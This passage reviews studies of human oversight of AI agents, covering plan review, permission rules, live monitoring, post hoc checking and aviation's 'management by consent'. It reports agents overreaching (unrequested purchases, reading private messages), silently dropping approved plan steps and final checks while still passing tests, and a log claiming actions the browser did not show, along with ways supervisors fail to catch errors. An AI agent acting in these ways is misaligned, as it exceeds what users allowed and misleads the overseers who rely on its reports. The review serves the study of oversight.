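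Crowd workers who earn an extra £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result may review less carefully than people who do such work regularly. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues instead recruited 18 experienced Python users and told them that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

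Each person analysed data with three interfaces, all running on GPT-4 Turbo. Phasewise listed its assumptions about the data and a plan for the whole task, and let the user edit them before it wrote any code. Stepwise presented assumptions and code for one step at a time. The third interface was an ordinary chat that attempted the whole task and then accepted follow-up requests. Phasewise is close to plan review, and Stepwise is closer to approving work during execution.

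The researchers built two problems into each task and tested each task ten times on every interface to confirm that the AI always failed without help. In one task, a request for the top-rated Nivea products, the AI overlooked the company's sub-brands and did not extract usable numbers from the ratings column. Both mistakes depend on assumptions that a user might never see in a normal plan. Phasewise and Stepwise listed these assumptions as separate, editable items, which made them easier to inspect.

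In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants still declared the task finished while a problem remained. This happened 13 times with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, out of 36 attempts each. Neither these differences nor those in completion time were significant, but the study had too few participants to rule out a useful advantage for either interface.

Participants nevertheless felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise than with chat, and found it easier to intervene when something was wrong. One said that editable assumptions encouraged criticism, whereas fixed ones were easy to accept. Kazemitabaar and colleagues caution that these reports are about perceived control and that future work should measure actual control.

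Participants in the experiment could also lose work by returning to an earlier decision. When they changed an assumption near the beginning of an analysis, the system regenerated everything below it and ignored any edits they had already made there, so some participants avoided useful corrections. Plan review has an advantage here because the user can change an assumption before there is any later work to lose, though the size of that advantage depends on the software. Because every task contained errors, the study could not measure how often people would have spoiled correct work.

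Other systems involve users in both stages, so tests of the whole system cannot compare the two. *Cocoa* (2024) compared a document editor, in which users could plan and carry out steps with an agent, with a chat-based version without those features. Users of the editor spent 21.5% of their time on co-planning. They changed the text of steps 28 times, added 12 steps and deleted only 4. In contrast, deletion was the most frequent of the button edits that He and colleagues counted. These figures show how people used the combined system, but any benefit could come from the planning features, the execution features or both.

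### Fewer problems or better corrections

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 participants in a live web environment, whereas the experiments described above used simulations or data files. It compared four oversight strategies that differed in how the user and agent divide the work (delegation structure) and how closely the user takes part (level of engagement).

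The experiments measured separately how often the agent took a problematic action and how often the user intervened successfully once such an action was visible. A simple success rate would combine these two outcomes. The plan-based strategies had lower rates of problematic actions, but they did not improve successful intervention as much.

Harm depends on both how often the agent does something problematic and how often the user corrects it. Suppose that, without a plan, an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks and the user corrects half of these cases, leaving 20 that do harm. If a plan-based strategy reduces the problematic cases to 20 and the user still corrects half, only 10 do harm, even though the user is no better at intervening.

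Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the oversight strategy affected which problems users met more reliably than whether users could correct them. This is plausible, but the difference could look larger than it is for two reasons. If planning removes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to notice, so the correction rate could stay flat even if users had become better at correcting any given mistake. Preventing problems also leaves fewer of them on which to measure correction, so the correction rate is less certain than the rate at which users met problems.

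It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from people reading the plan. An agent may work better because it has written down its steps, or because the user has had to state the goal more precisely. The results of He and colleagues make this possibility worth taking seriously. Their agent always wrote a plan first, and the planning stage varied only in whether a person could edit it. Human involvement at that stage made the plans slightly worse on average. This result and the overall benefit could both be real if plans are useful but many users are poor at improving them.

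The participants' accounts help explain why corrections were difficult. Whether people intervened depended partly on which controls they had, but also on whether a risky moment seemed to require judgment. In the flight example from the beginning, the user may not see a ticked insurance box among ten other fields as a decision, and so may see no reason to press the stop button. More controls would not help unless the interface also drew attention to the box.

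No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, but those differences depended on the context. He et al. found no significant effect of involvement on general trust in the agent, so users' trust can't be used to tell which form of oversight protects them better.

### What the two designs leave open

He and colleagues could attribute a result to a particular stage because their participants all received the same six initial plans and the researchers knew the correct outcome of each task. However, the setting was artificial, since software restricted both the agent's actions and the user's corrections. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic setting, a live web environment in which the agent's behaviour could vary. But the strategies in their study differed in both delegation and engagement, so it is harder to tell whether a specific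 act, such as reading the plan, caused a difference.

Neither study settles how to oversee the most capable agents of late 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to produce any valid action, which should be much rarer now. As agents improve, more of their plans are sound, so a review is less likely to help and more likely to interfere.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, when the agent then ran alone, plan editing raised accuracy by 10 percentage points in task 1, where the plan had an error, and lowered it by about 10 points on average in the three tasks with sound plans. If those effects were typical, a rough calculation suggests that editing would improve overall accuracy only if more than half of all plans had an error like the one in task 1. If a tenth of plans had such errors, editing would lower accuracy by about 8 points. Users who know their own project well should do less damage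 than people new to the plan format, so the true threshold may be much lower. A better agent's remaining errors may also be harder to find.

The evidence is also weak for long tasks. Most tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* needed two to four different actions, so participants could confirm each one without losing track of the goal. Users could not realistically do this with an agent that works for hours. A long run gives the agent more chances to encounter situations the plan did not cover, and the user more time to get tired or leave. A single study session provides little evidence about whether people would still check carefully at the end of a working day.

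People might review an agent's plan more or less carefully in real use than in a paid study. They might read it more closely if the agent could empty their own savings account, or approve it quickly if they were late for work. *Plan-Then-Execute* also counted a wrongly set alarm and a wrong 12,000-dollar card payment as one incorrect result each, so its averages do not show whether involvement during planning or during execution would prevent more harm.

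### Rules set before the agent starts

A later experiment compared decisions made in advance with decisions made action by action, though the advance decisions were permission rules rather than plans. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

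One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model passed to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

People who set rules in advance blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action and 53.9% for those who had help from the model. After adjustment, the gap between advance rules and action-by-action approval was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between advance rules and model assistance was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

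Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still had to stop and request approval. When it did, they approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to decide on everything. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in the group with rules, users had clicked to approve 133.

Overreach went ahead in 148 of 245 cases (60%) even when the count includes everything that the rules blocked automatically, so the rules filtering out actions that people would have refused does not fully explain the result. One possible explanation is that people felt protected by the rules they had written and became less careful when a request appeared. Yan's comparison cannot confirm this, because the conditions differed in several ways. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan placed some later participants only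 in the group with rules to increase its size.

The rules reduced interruptions from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, as they had with the more structured interfaces in the data-analysis experiment. Again, this feeling poorly predicted the errors that went uncaught.

Some overreach does little harm. Calling the airport to confirm a flight was outside the assigned tasks, but 88% of the people who decided on every action allowed it, perhaps because they thought it useful. Publishing the user's travel plans could do more harm, and only 21% of them allowed it. Yan's main measure weights both actions equally.

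The few firm prohibitions, 16 "never" rules, blocked 31 cases of overreach without a request for approval. Ten of them concerned private information, the only category in which every attempted action was overreach. In other categories, a ban could also have blocked actions the user wanted. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. A plan can be more specific than these rules, because it can include the ride and leave out the pass. Yan's result is therefore stronger evidence against broad permissions that postpone the decision than against a plan that names the purchases the agent may make.

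## Experiments on reviewing plans

A plan that lists every purchase protects a user only if the user reads it. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they read agents' plans. They then built a tool to make plans easier to review, compared it with existing plan modes, and checked whether agents followed the approved plans.

### How programmers read plans

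Six of the ten interviewees skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or let them through with little review. One spent under five minutes on a plan but checked every line of the finished code. Another would read at most a page, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

Five interviewees had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes later or expected to inspect the result. This can be reasonable, since someone who will read all the code anyway gains less from reading the plan. But another interviewee barely reviewed the finished code because they had "already" seen it in the plan. If the agent had departed from the plan, that person could easily have missed it.

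Careful reading would not have revealed every error the interviewees described. One agent proposed a dependency that was unworkable because of a network constraint another team had recorded deep in its own wiki. Another interviewee said some constraints were unwritten and known only to a colleague. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work, which was harder to judge in unfamiliar code.

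Felder and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks, so the numbers do not show how common these habits are among programmers in general.

### A plan format designed for review

Waypoint is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that works with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its plans start with the expected result, what the work excludes, and which code, documents and outside systems the agent did and did not inspect.

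The plan then lists the agent's important assumptions and the support for each one, which may be evidence in the code, a named outside source, or a scheduled later check. If an assumption has no support, the agent must state what happens if it is false. The plan also gives the reasons for important decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected. The Claude Code prompt that Ronacher found told the agent to leave out such alternatives. Each phase ends with "gates", criteria that the agent must test or a person must judge. Code-level detail stays hidden until the reader opens it.

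In the flight example, such a plan might list "the traveller needs no checked suitcase" as an unsupported assumption. The user could then reject it without having to remember the suitcase on their own. This only works if the agent recognizes that it is making an assumption. Waypoint instructs the agent to reread its draft for unstated assumptions, but that may not help with a fact the agent has never encountered, like the constraint in the other team's wiki.

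Reviewers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, and add or remove criteria. Waypoint treats any assumption or decision they do not reject as accepted. This avoids a long series of confirmations, but the record does not show whether the reviewer agreed with an assumption or never read it.

### What reviewers did with the extra structure

Sixteen people with software experience each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users reorder and pin bookmarks in a list. Each person planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with an agent's built-in plan mode. Half used Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They accepted a plan when they believed the agent could carry it out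 reliably on its own, and they never saw the resulting code.

Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 with the built-in modes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Felder and colleagues split participants' comments, edits and prompts into separate interventions and sorted them by purpose.

| What the intervention concerned | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
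|---|---|---|
| Tests, gates or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Required software behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Further detail | 8 | 3 |
| Approval of a specific proposal | 8 | 0 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Implementation choices | 6 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

Participants made 35 requests about behaviour or verification with Waypoint and 13 with the built-in modes. Much of this difference came from the extra time they spent with Waypoint. Per hour, they made about 7.3 such requests with Waypoint and 5.9 with the built-in modes. Waypoint also shows a checklist of criteria, which may prompt people to ask for more tests. Participants' attention remained selective with both tools, and in seven of the 32 sessions they did not intervene at all.

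Participants were more willing to let the agent execute a Waypoint plan without further changes, rating their agreement at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. They also felt more in control and better able to judge the plan's assumptions. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do.

However, participants' scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly, and neither did their ratings of whether the plans were correct. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the codebase in general, so it could easily have missed an improvement in how well participants understood the plan.

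The researchers did not plant errors in the plans, so they could not measure how many errors people caught. Some interventions corrected the agent, but others added something new, such as a 30-day limit for items in the trash. People engaged more with the content of Waypoint plans, but the results do not show that they would have noticed more of the agent's mistakes.

### From the approved plan to the finished code

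Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, but so did 16 more that agents produced without a plan, so the tests cannot show that planning or review improved the software. The tests also did not cover the visible interface. In one run from a built-in plan mode, the agent passed every test even though it stopped after the server-side work and never made the planned web and mobile changes.

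The participants' own requests provide a more sensitive measure. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that had entered an accepted plan and that they could check against the code, the tests or the record of the agent's actions. Agents followed 42 of them. They failed to follow 2 of 33 with Waypoint (6%) and 7 of 18 with the built-in modes (39%).

In one failure, a participant using a built-in plan mode wanted the agent to check the finished work against every requirement in the original request. The accepted plan ended with this check, but the agent stopped without doing it. In one of the Waypoint failures, a participant wanted the server to decide the order of a list. The plan required the page to use this order from the start and ruled out a method that would set it only after the page had become active in the browser. The agent used that method anyway.

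Reading either plan more carefully would not have prevented these failures, because both plans contained what the participant wanted. This experiment shows that agents sometimes drop points a reviewer has added, though larger studies of plan adherence can better estimate how often agents depart from plans.

The two failure rates are not strictly comparable because participants chose what to ask for, so the two groups of commitments differed in content as well as size. Six of the seven failures with the built-in modes involved tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments, all of which an agent can skip and still produce software that appears complete.

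After approval, Waypoint also instructs the agent to pass the gates and record evidence for each one. These instructions may have made the agent more likely to carry out a request for a test, even if the review itself was no better. The 51 commitments also came from only 13 people, and the researchers who built Waypoint judged whether agents had followed them.

### Co-planning with simulated and real users

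Reviewers can also influence a plan by answering questions before the agent writes it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft research system that asks about unclear requests, then shows an editable plan and waits for the user to accept it. If the system later decides that it needs a new plan, it must ask for approval again, but this doesn't protect the user from departures from the plan that the system fails to recognize.

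Mozannar and colleagues expect co-planning to resolve ambiguity and let users contribute what they know, such as which website officially sells a charger for their laptop. They also expect that users who have seen the plan will need to monitor the agent less closely. This would save time, but users might miss more execution errors.

The evaluation included tests without users, with simulated users and with real people. The tests without users ran with plan approval turned off, so the agent's 72.2% success rate with the model GPT-4o on WebVoyager, a set of browsing tasks, reflects only how well the agent works alone.

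The simulated users were programs that worked with the agent on GAIA, a set of questions with known answers. Such a test can show whether an agent makes good use of help, but not whether a person would notice a fault in its plan. People, unlike these programs, may skim a plan because they are in a hurry or press "Accept" out of habit. The studies with real people were qualitative, so they are more useful for learning how people use the features than for estimating how many errors they catch.

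The Cocoa experiment described earlier involved real users but tested planning and execution features together. Cocoa also lets users assign each step to the agent or to themselves, so someone who edits a plan may be dividing up the work rather than correcting a mistake. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of error detection.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested planning more directly by asking 24 spreadsheet users to complete one task with a prototype plan mode for Microsoft Excel and a similar task with the same agent but no plan mode. Half the participants created a budget and a schedule, and the other half used data to choose a holiday and a film.

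In plan mode, participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions. On average, each person stated 4.1 requirements in response to questions but only 0.7 after seeing a plan. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and two edited it directly, although 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

Plan mode affected when people gave their requirements more than it affected the finished spreadsheet. With plan mode, 14% of requirements came after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it. The finished spreadsheets had similar features, and almost everyone was satisfied in both cases. People took an average of 10.4 minutes with plan mode and 8.8 without it, but with plan mode they used fewer turns to refine the spreadsheet afterwards.

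Participants nevertheless preferred plan mode on nearly every measure of creativity and collaboration. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the editing features gave people a sense of control even when they did not use them. They also caution that the plan mode tutorial demonstrated more features than the other tutorial, which may have influenced these ratings.

In this experiment, clarifying questions seemed more useful than the plan itself for learning what a user wants. But the spreadsheet tasks were open-ended and had no planted errors, so the experiment cannot show whether questions prevented consequential mistakes.

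### Preferring a plan and benefiting from it

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of two plans will work better. The 126 participants answered multi-step maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models. For each of the 300 questions, participants chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two plans at random and carried it out themselves, with a calculator or web search.

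The researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score for each plan, using a statistical method from educational testing that allows for differences in skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Individuals also did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had preferred, so differences in personal taste do not explain the result.

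People may have judged the plans somewhat better than these figures suggest. Balepur and colleagues counted each tie as half right, which pulls the score towards 50%. People carried out each plan only about seven times on average, so chance could also have affected which plan in a pair appeared more helpful.

The researchers also had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans. Participants preferred the plan that worked better for the agent in 55.3% of the maths pairs and 49.0% of the trivia pairs. This test is closer to reviewing an agent's plan, although participants were choosing a plan to use themselves.

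Participants tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter plans helped somewhat with trivia, but none of the text features the researchers measured predicted which maths plans helped. In one pair of maths plans, every participant preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer. The other plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

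Other flaws appeared only when people carried out the plan. One question was about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works. Most people preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". But five people who searched for the first phrase landed on an irrelevant page about the film *John Carter*. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent using especially unhelpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly.

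They had checked the plans for quality beforehand, so participants were usually choosing between two workable plans. Finding a serious mistake in a single plan is a different task and may be easier. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat satisfaction with a plan as evidence that it will work. The same caution applies to Waypoint's plans, which participants rated as more complete and satisfying.

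### Management by consent on the flight deck

Aviation researchers studied approval before execution long before language-model agents existed. Under "management by consent", an automated system proposes an action and needs the operator's agreement before it proceeds. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each scenario contained a different conflict, so the researchers could measure whether pilots detected it.

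The conflicts were of two types, defined earlier in Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance is unsuitable or impossible, as when a pilot is told to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automated system does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected way. A goal conflict resembles a planning error, and an implementation conflict resembles an error in translating a plan into actions.

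Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automated systems and to pilots' difficulty predicting what those systems would do.

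Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. In some flight computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. Pilots tend to check that the change they expected has happened, so they often miss the deletion. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to move a return flight to Tuesday could check only the new date and approve the change without noticing that the airline's website also removed the suitcase from the booking.

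People can miss necessary information even when it is displayed. In one simulator study that Olson reviews, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. This supports Waypoint's attempt to separate important assumptions from code-level detail.

Another simulator study in the same review, from 1999, tested a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some thought the autopilot was faulty and tried to fix it. Co-planning might reduce such problems, because users who supply the dates and limits themselves may remember them better. But Olson notes that automation can improve awareness if it reduces workload without hiding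 useful feedback.

In Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems both contributed to poor detection of conflicts. A general warning not to trust an agent may therefore help little unless users also know what to check.

Pilots responding to a clearance during a descent have less time than most people reading a plan, so their rate of missed conflicts can't be applied directly to people reviewing AI agents' plans. But the pilots were trained professionals working with a familiar type of aircraft, so experience alone is unlikely to prevent missed conflicts.

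### What a reviewer can see in a plan

A reviewer can spot a wrong goal, a missing step or an unsuitable limit in a plan if they know enough to recognize it. They can also question an assumption if the agent has written it down. But the plan may not show a constraint the agent never discovered, a search that will lead to the wrong page, or an extra change a tool will make. The reviewer also cannot tell from the plan whether the agent will run a final check it promises.

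A better format can show more of the agent's assumptions and where its research stopped. Existing experiments give stronger evidence that such formats increase reviewers' confidence and engagement than that they help reviewers detect errors. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted neatly structured plans at about the same rate whether or not the plans contained errors. Waypoint's labels might help people find those errors, or its more polished appearance might make the plans even more convincing. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same faulty and sound plans in different formats, then count both the errors they caught and the sound steps they made worse.

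The improvement in detection would also have to justify the 9.8 minutes that Waypoint added to review and revision. In the earlier example, a task had a 20% chance of a planning error, and ordinary plan review caught half of those errors. If each uncaught error wasted 300 minutes, the longer review would have to catch about 66% of planning errors to save as much time as it added. If each wasted only 60 minutes, even catching every planning error would not save that much time. These figures treat all the added time as lost, although users can do something else while the agent revises the plan.

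## Experiments on watching and interrupting agents

Zhu and Cai point out that monitoring can catch detailed mistakes that approving a high-level plan cannot. This works only if the user notices the error, stops the agent in time, and corrects it. In the flight example, the user has to see that the agent has selected Saturday, interrupt before it pays, and make sure it changes the date on the airline's page, not just in its own summary of the trip.

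A failure at any step can undo success at the others. In a hypothetical example, a user notices 60% of errors, stops the agent in time for 70% of those, and gets a correct result after 70% of the interruptions. Monitoring then repairs only about 29% of errors. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps.

### Noticing an error during a run

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes participants who realized only while watching the agent that they had not mentioned a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste. Others stepped in because the agent had ignored a stated requirement, such as a $100 limit on shoes, or kept repeating an action that did not work. Some took over early to prevent a mistake they could not undo, particularly in tasks that had gone wrong before.

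Users can watch an agent closely and still misunderstand what is happening. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants watched the agent attentively, but many lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. One participant mistook a technical description of the web page for the agent's reasoning, and then incorrectly described what the agent had done.

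In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Only the first study involved a running agent. Its participants supervised three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

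The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipes and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes cause errors, and they did not run the agent unsupervised for comparison, so these figures do not show how many errors supervision prevented.

The aquarium task shows that monitoring can fail both when people miss an agent's error and when they notice it. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both requested resident prices, but the agent did not provide them.

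In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. Zhou, Roy and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch between an agent's list of actions and its screenshots.

### Checking finished work

Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, so in the other two studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. These studies test post hoc review rather than live monitoring, but they show how well people find errors in a static record of an agent's steps.

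One study compared three ways to summarize the record of an agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, much as participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted neatly structured plans.

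In the final study, the researchers built the specification into Magentic-UI's record and compared it with the original display. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The apparent gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when they used the old display. With the new interface, participants were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, up from 3.6. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence, because the researchers ticked a requirement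 whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it was not.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, also tested finished work, but they planted the errors. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks in which a coding agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code with a blatant one. Code with a silent defect passed the checks that participants had to run, while code with a blatant defect failed them and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

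Participants easily spotted the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, so their behavioural oversight looked good. But they tested something relevant to the requirements in only 40 tasks. They produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognized it in 30 and fixed it in 26, with two more repairs by other routes.

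In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To come up with that test, the person has to think of what could be wrong. A reviewer faces the same difficulty when a plan leaves out an assumption.

Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish effective from ineffective checking. Across all participants, people who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often and over shorter distances, but this pattern did not hold among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another. Time was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. People who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading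 or thinking. A product that confirms only that the user is looking at the screen therefore provides little assurance that the user would notice an error.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people using a mostly reliable agent will rarely see the failures that make them more careful.

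### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing live monitoring. The researchers asked 22 people to supervise OpenAI's web agent Operator on websites with "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices they did not intend. Participants watched recordings of the agent and could pause them, or skip the rest of a task if they disagreed with what it was doing. They could not redirect the agent, so the experiment tested whether people would notice a problem and stop the task, but not whether they could get it back on track.

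Each person supervised the agent on eight tasks and did eight others alone. On average across the 16 manipulations, people avoided them 85% of the time when supervising and 72% of the time when working alone. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its results table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines.

Much of this success may be due to Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Human supervisors did worst on those same five.

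| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

In the five cases where Operator left the decision to the user, supervisors failed to stop nearly half of the manipulations. They had little to prevent in the other 11 cases if the agent already behaved well. The experiment did not compare supervision with the agent acting alone, so it cannot show how much supervision helped.

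Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study could not measure how often participants would interrupt a harmless run for the same reason.

The display also divided people's attention because it showed the agent's text in one panel and the browser in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about other products. In the flight example, a user could be reading "choosing the cheapest fare" while the agent leaves the insurance box ticked.

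### Stopping an agent before an irreversible action

An interruption helps only if it comes while the outcome can still change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this by rerunning failed tasks with one action replaced. All the supervisors were AI models.

The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they refunded late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The simulation always responds in the same way to the same actions, so the researchers could restore its exact state before any step. They scored an intervention as follows:

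1. Restore the run to the moment before the chosen step.
2. Carry out the replacement action and let the same agent continue alone, five times.
3. Restore the run again, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue five times.
4. Subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement.

The subtraction removes successes the agent would have achieved on another try without help. In one 44-step task about a late delivery, seven models proposed a better email to the customer at step 43. The agent succeeded in all five tries with the new email, compared with one in five when it repeated its own, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which cut the successes from three to none. These models had seen the whole failed run, so an intervention can make things worse even with hindsight.

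In the live test, five models supervised 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and the proposed action. It could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. It did not know how the run would end.

The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but they raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. Deciding to intervene was evidently easier than choosing the right action at the right moment. Correction was also the harder part to improve in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with human supervisors.

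OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it diagnosed finished runs, but by only 31 when it supervised the same runs live. In the live test, it often intervened early and made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The three other models tested both ways showed no significant difference, so hindsight does not always help this much.

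False alarms occurred in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful runs and did little damage. However, most runs in this test failed. If only 5 runs in 100 were failing, a supervisor that raised false alarms in 2 of every 25 successful runs would interrupt about 8 good runs for every 5 bad ones.

Canale and Soulis call this live oversight, but it is closer to action confirmation, because the software stopped the run and presented the decision. A person in the same position would face an average of 17 decisions per run and might start approving them out of habit.

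### Getting the agent back on course

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models acted on interruptions in 165 web tasks. In each task, a simulated user interrupted to add a missing requirement, correct a wrong detail or withdraw an unnecessary one. A language model wrote the messages, and the researchers checked that each was necessary for the right answer.

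The agent first carried out the original request to the end. The researchers then replayed that run up to 60% of its length, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. They did not reset anything, so the agent still had to deal with any forms it had filled in and pages it had opened.

When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Without the message, Opus would have satisfied the final request in 13% of tasks. Most successes came within about ten actions after the interruption, and further actions helped little.

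Interruptions changed the average number of actions by less than one in these tasks, but they made the models generate more text. The increase was usually largest when the agent would have failed with or without the interruption, because it often kept working without making progress. Continued activity is therefore not a reliable sign that the agent has understood the correction. For each model, interruptions also led to failure in one to five tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

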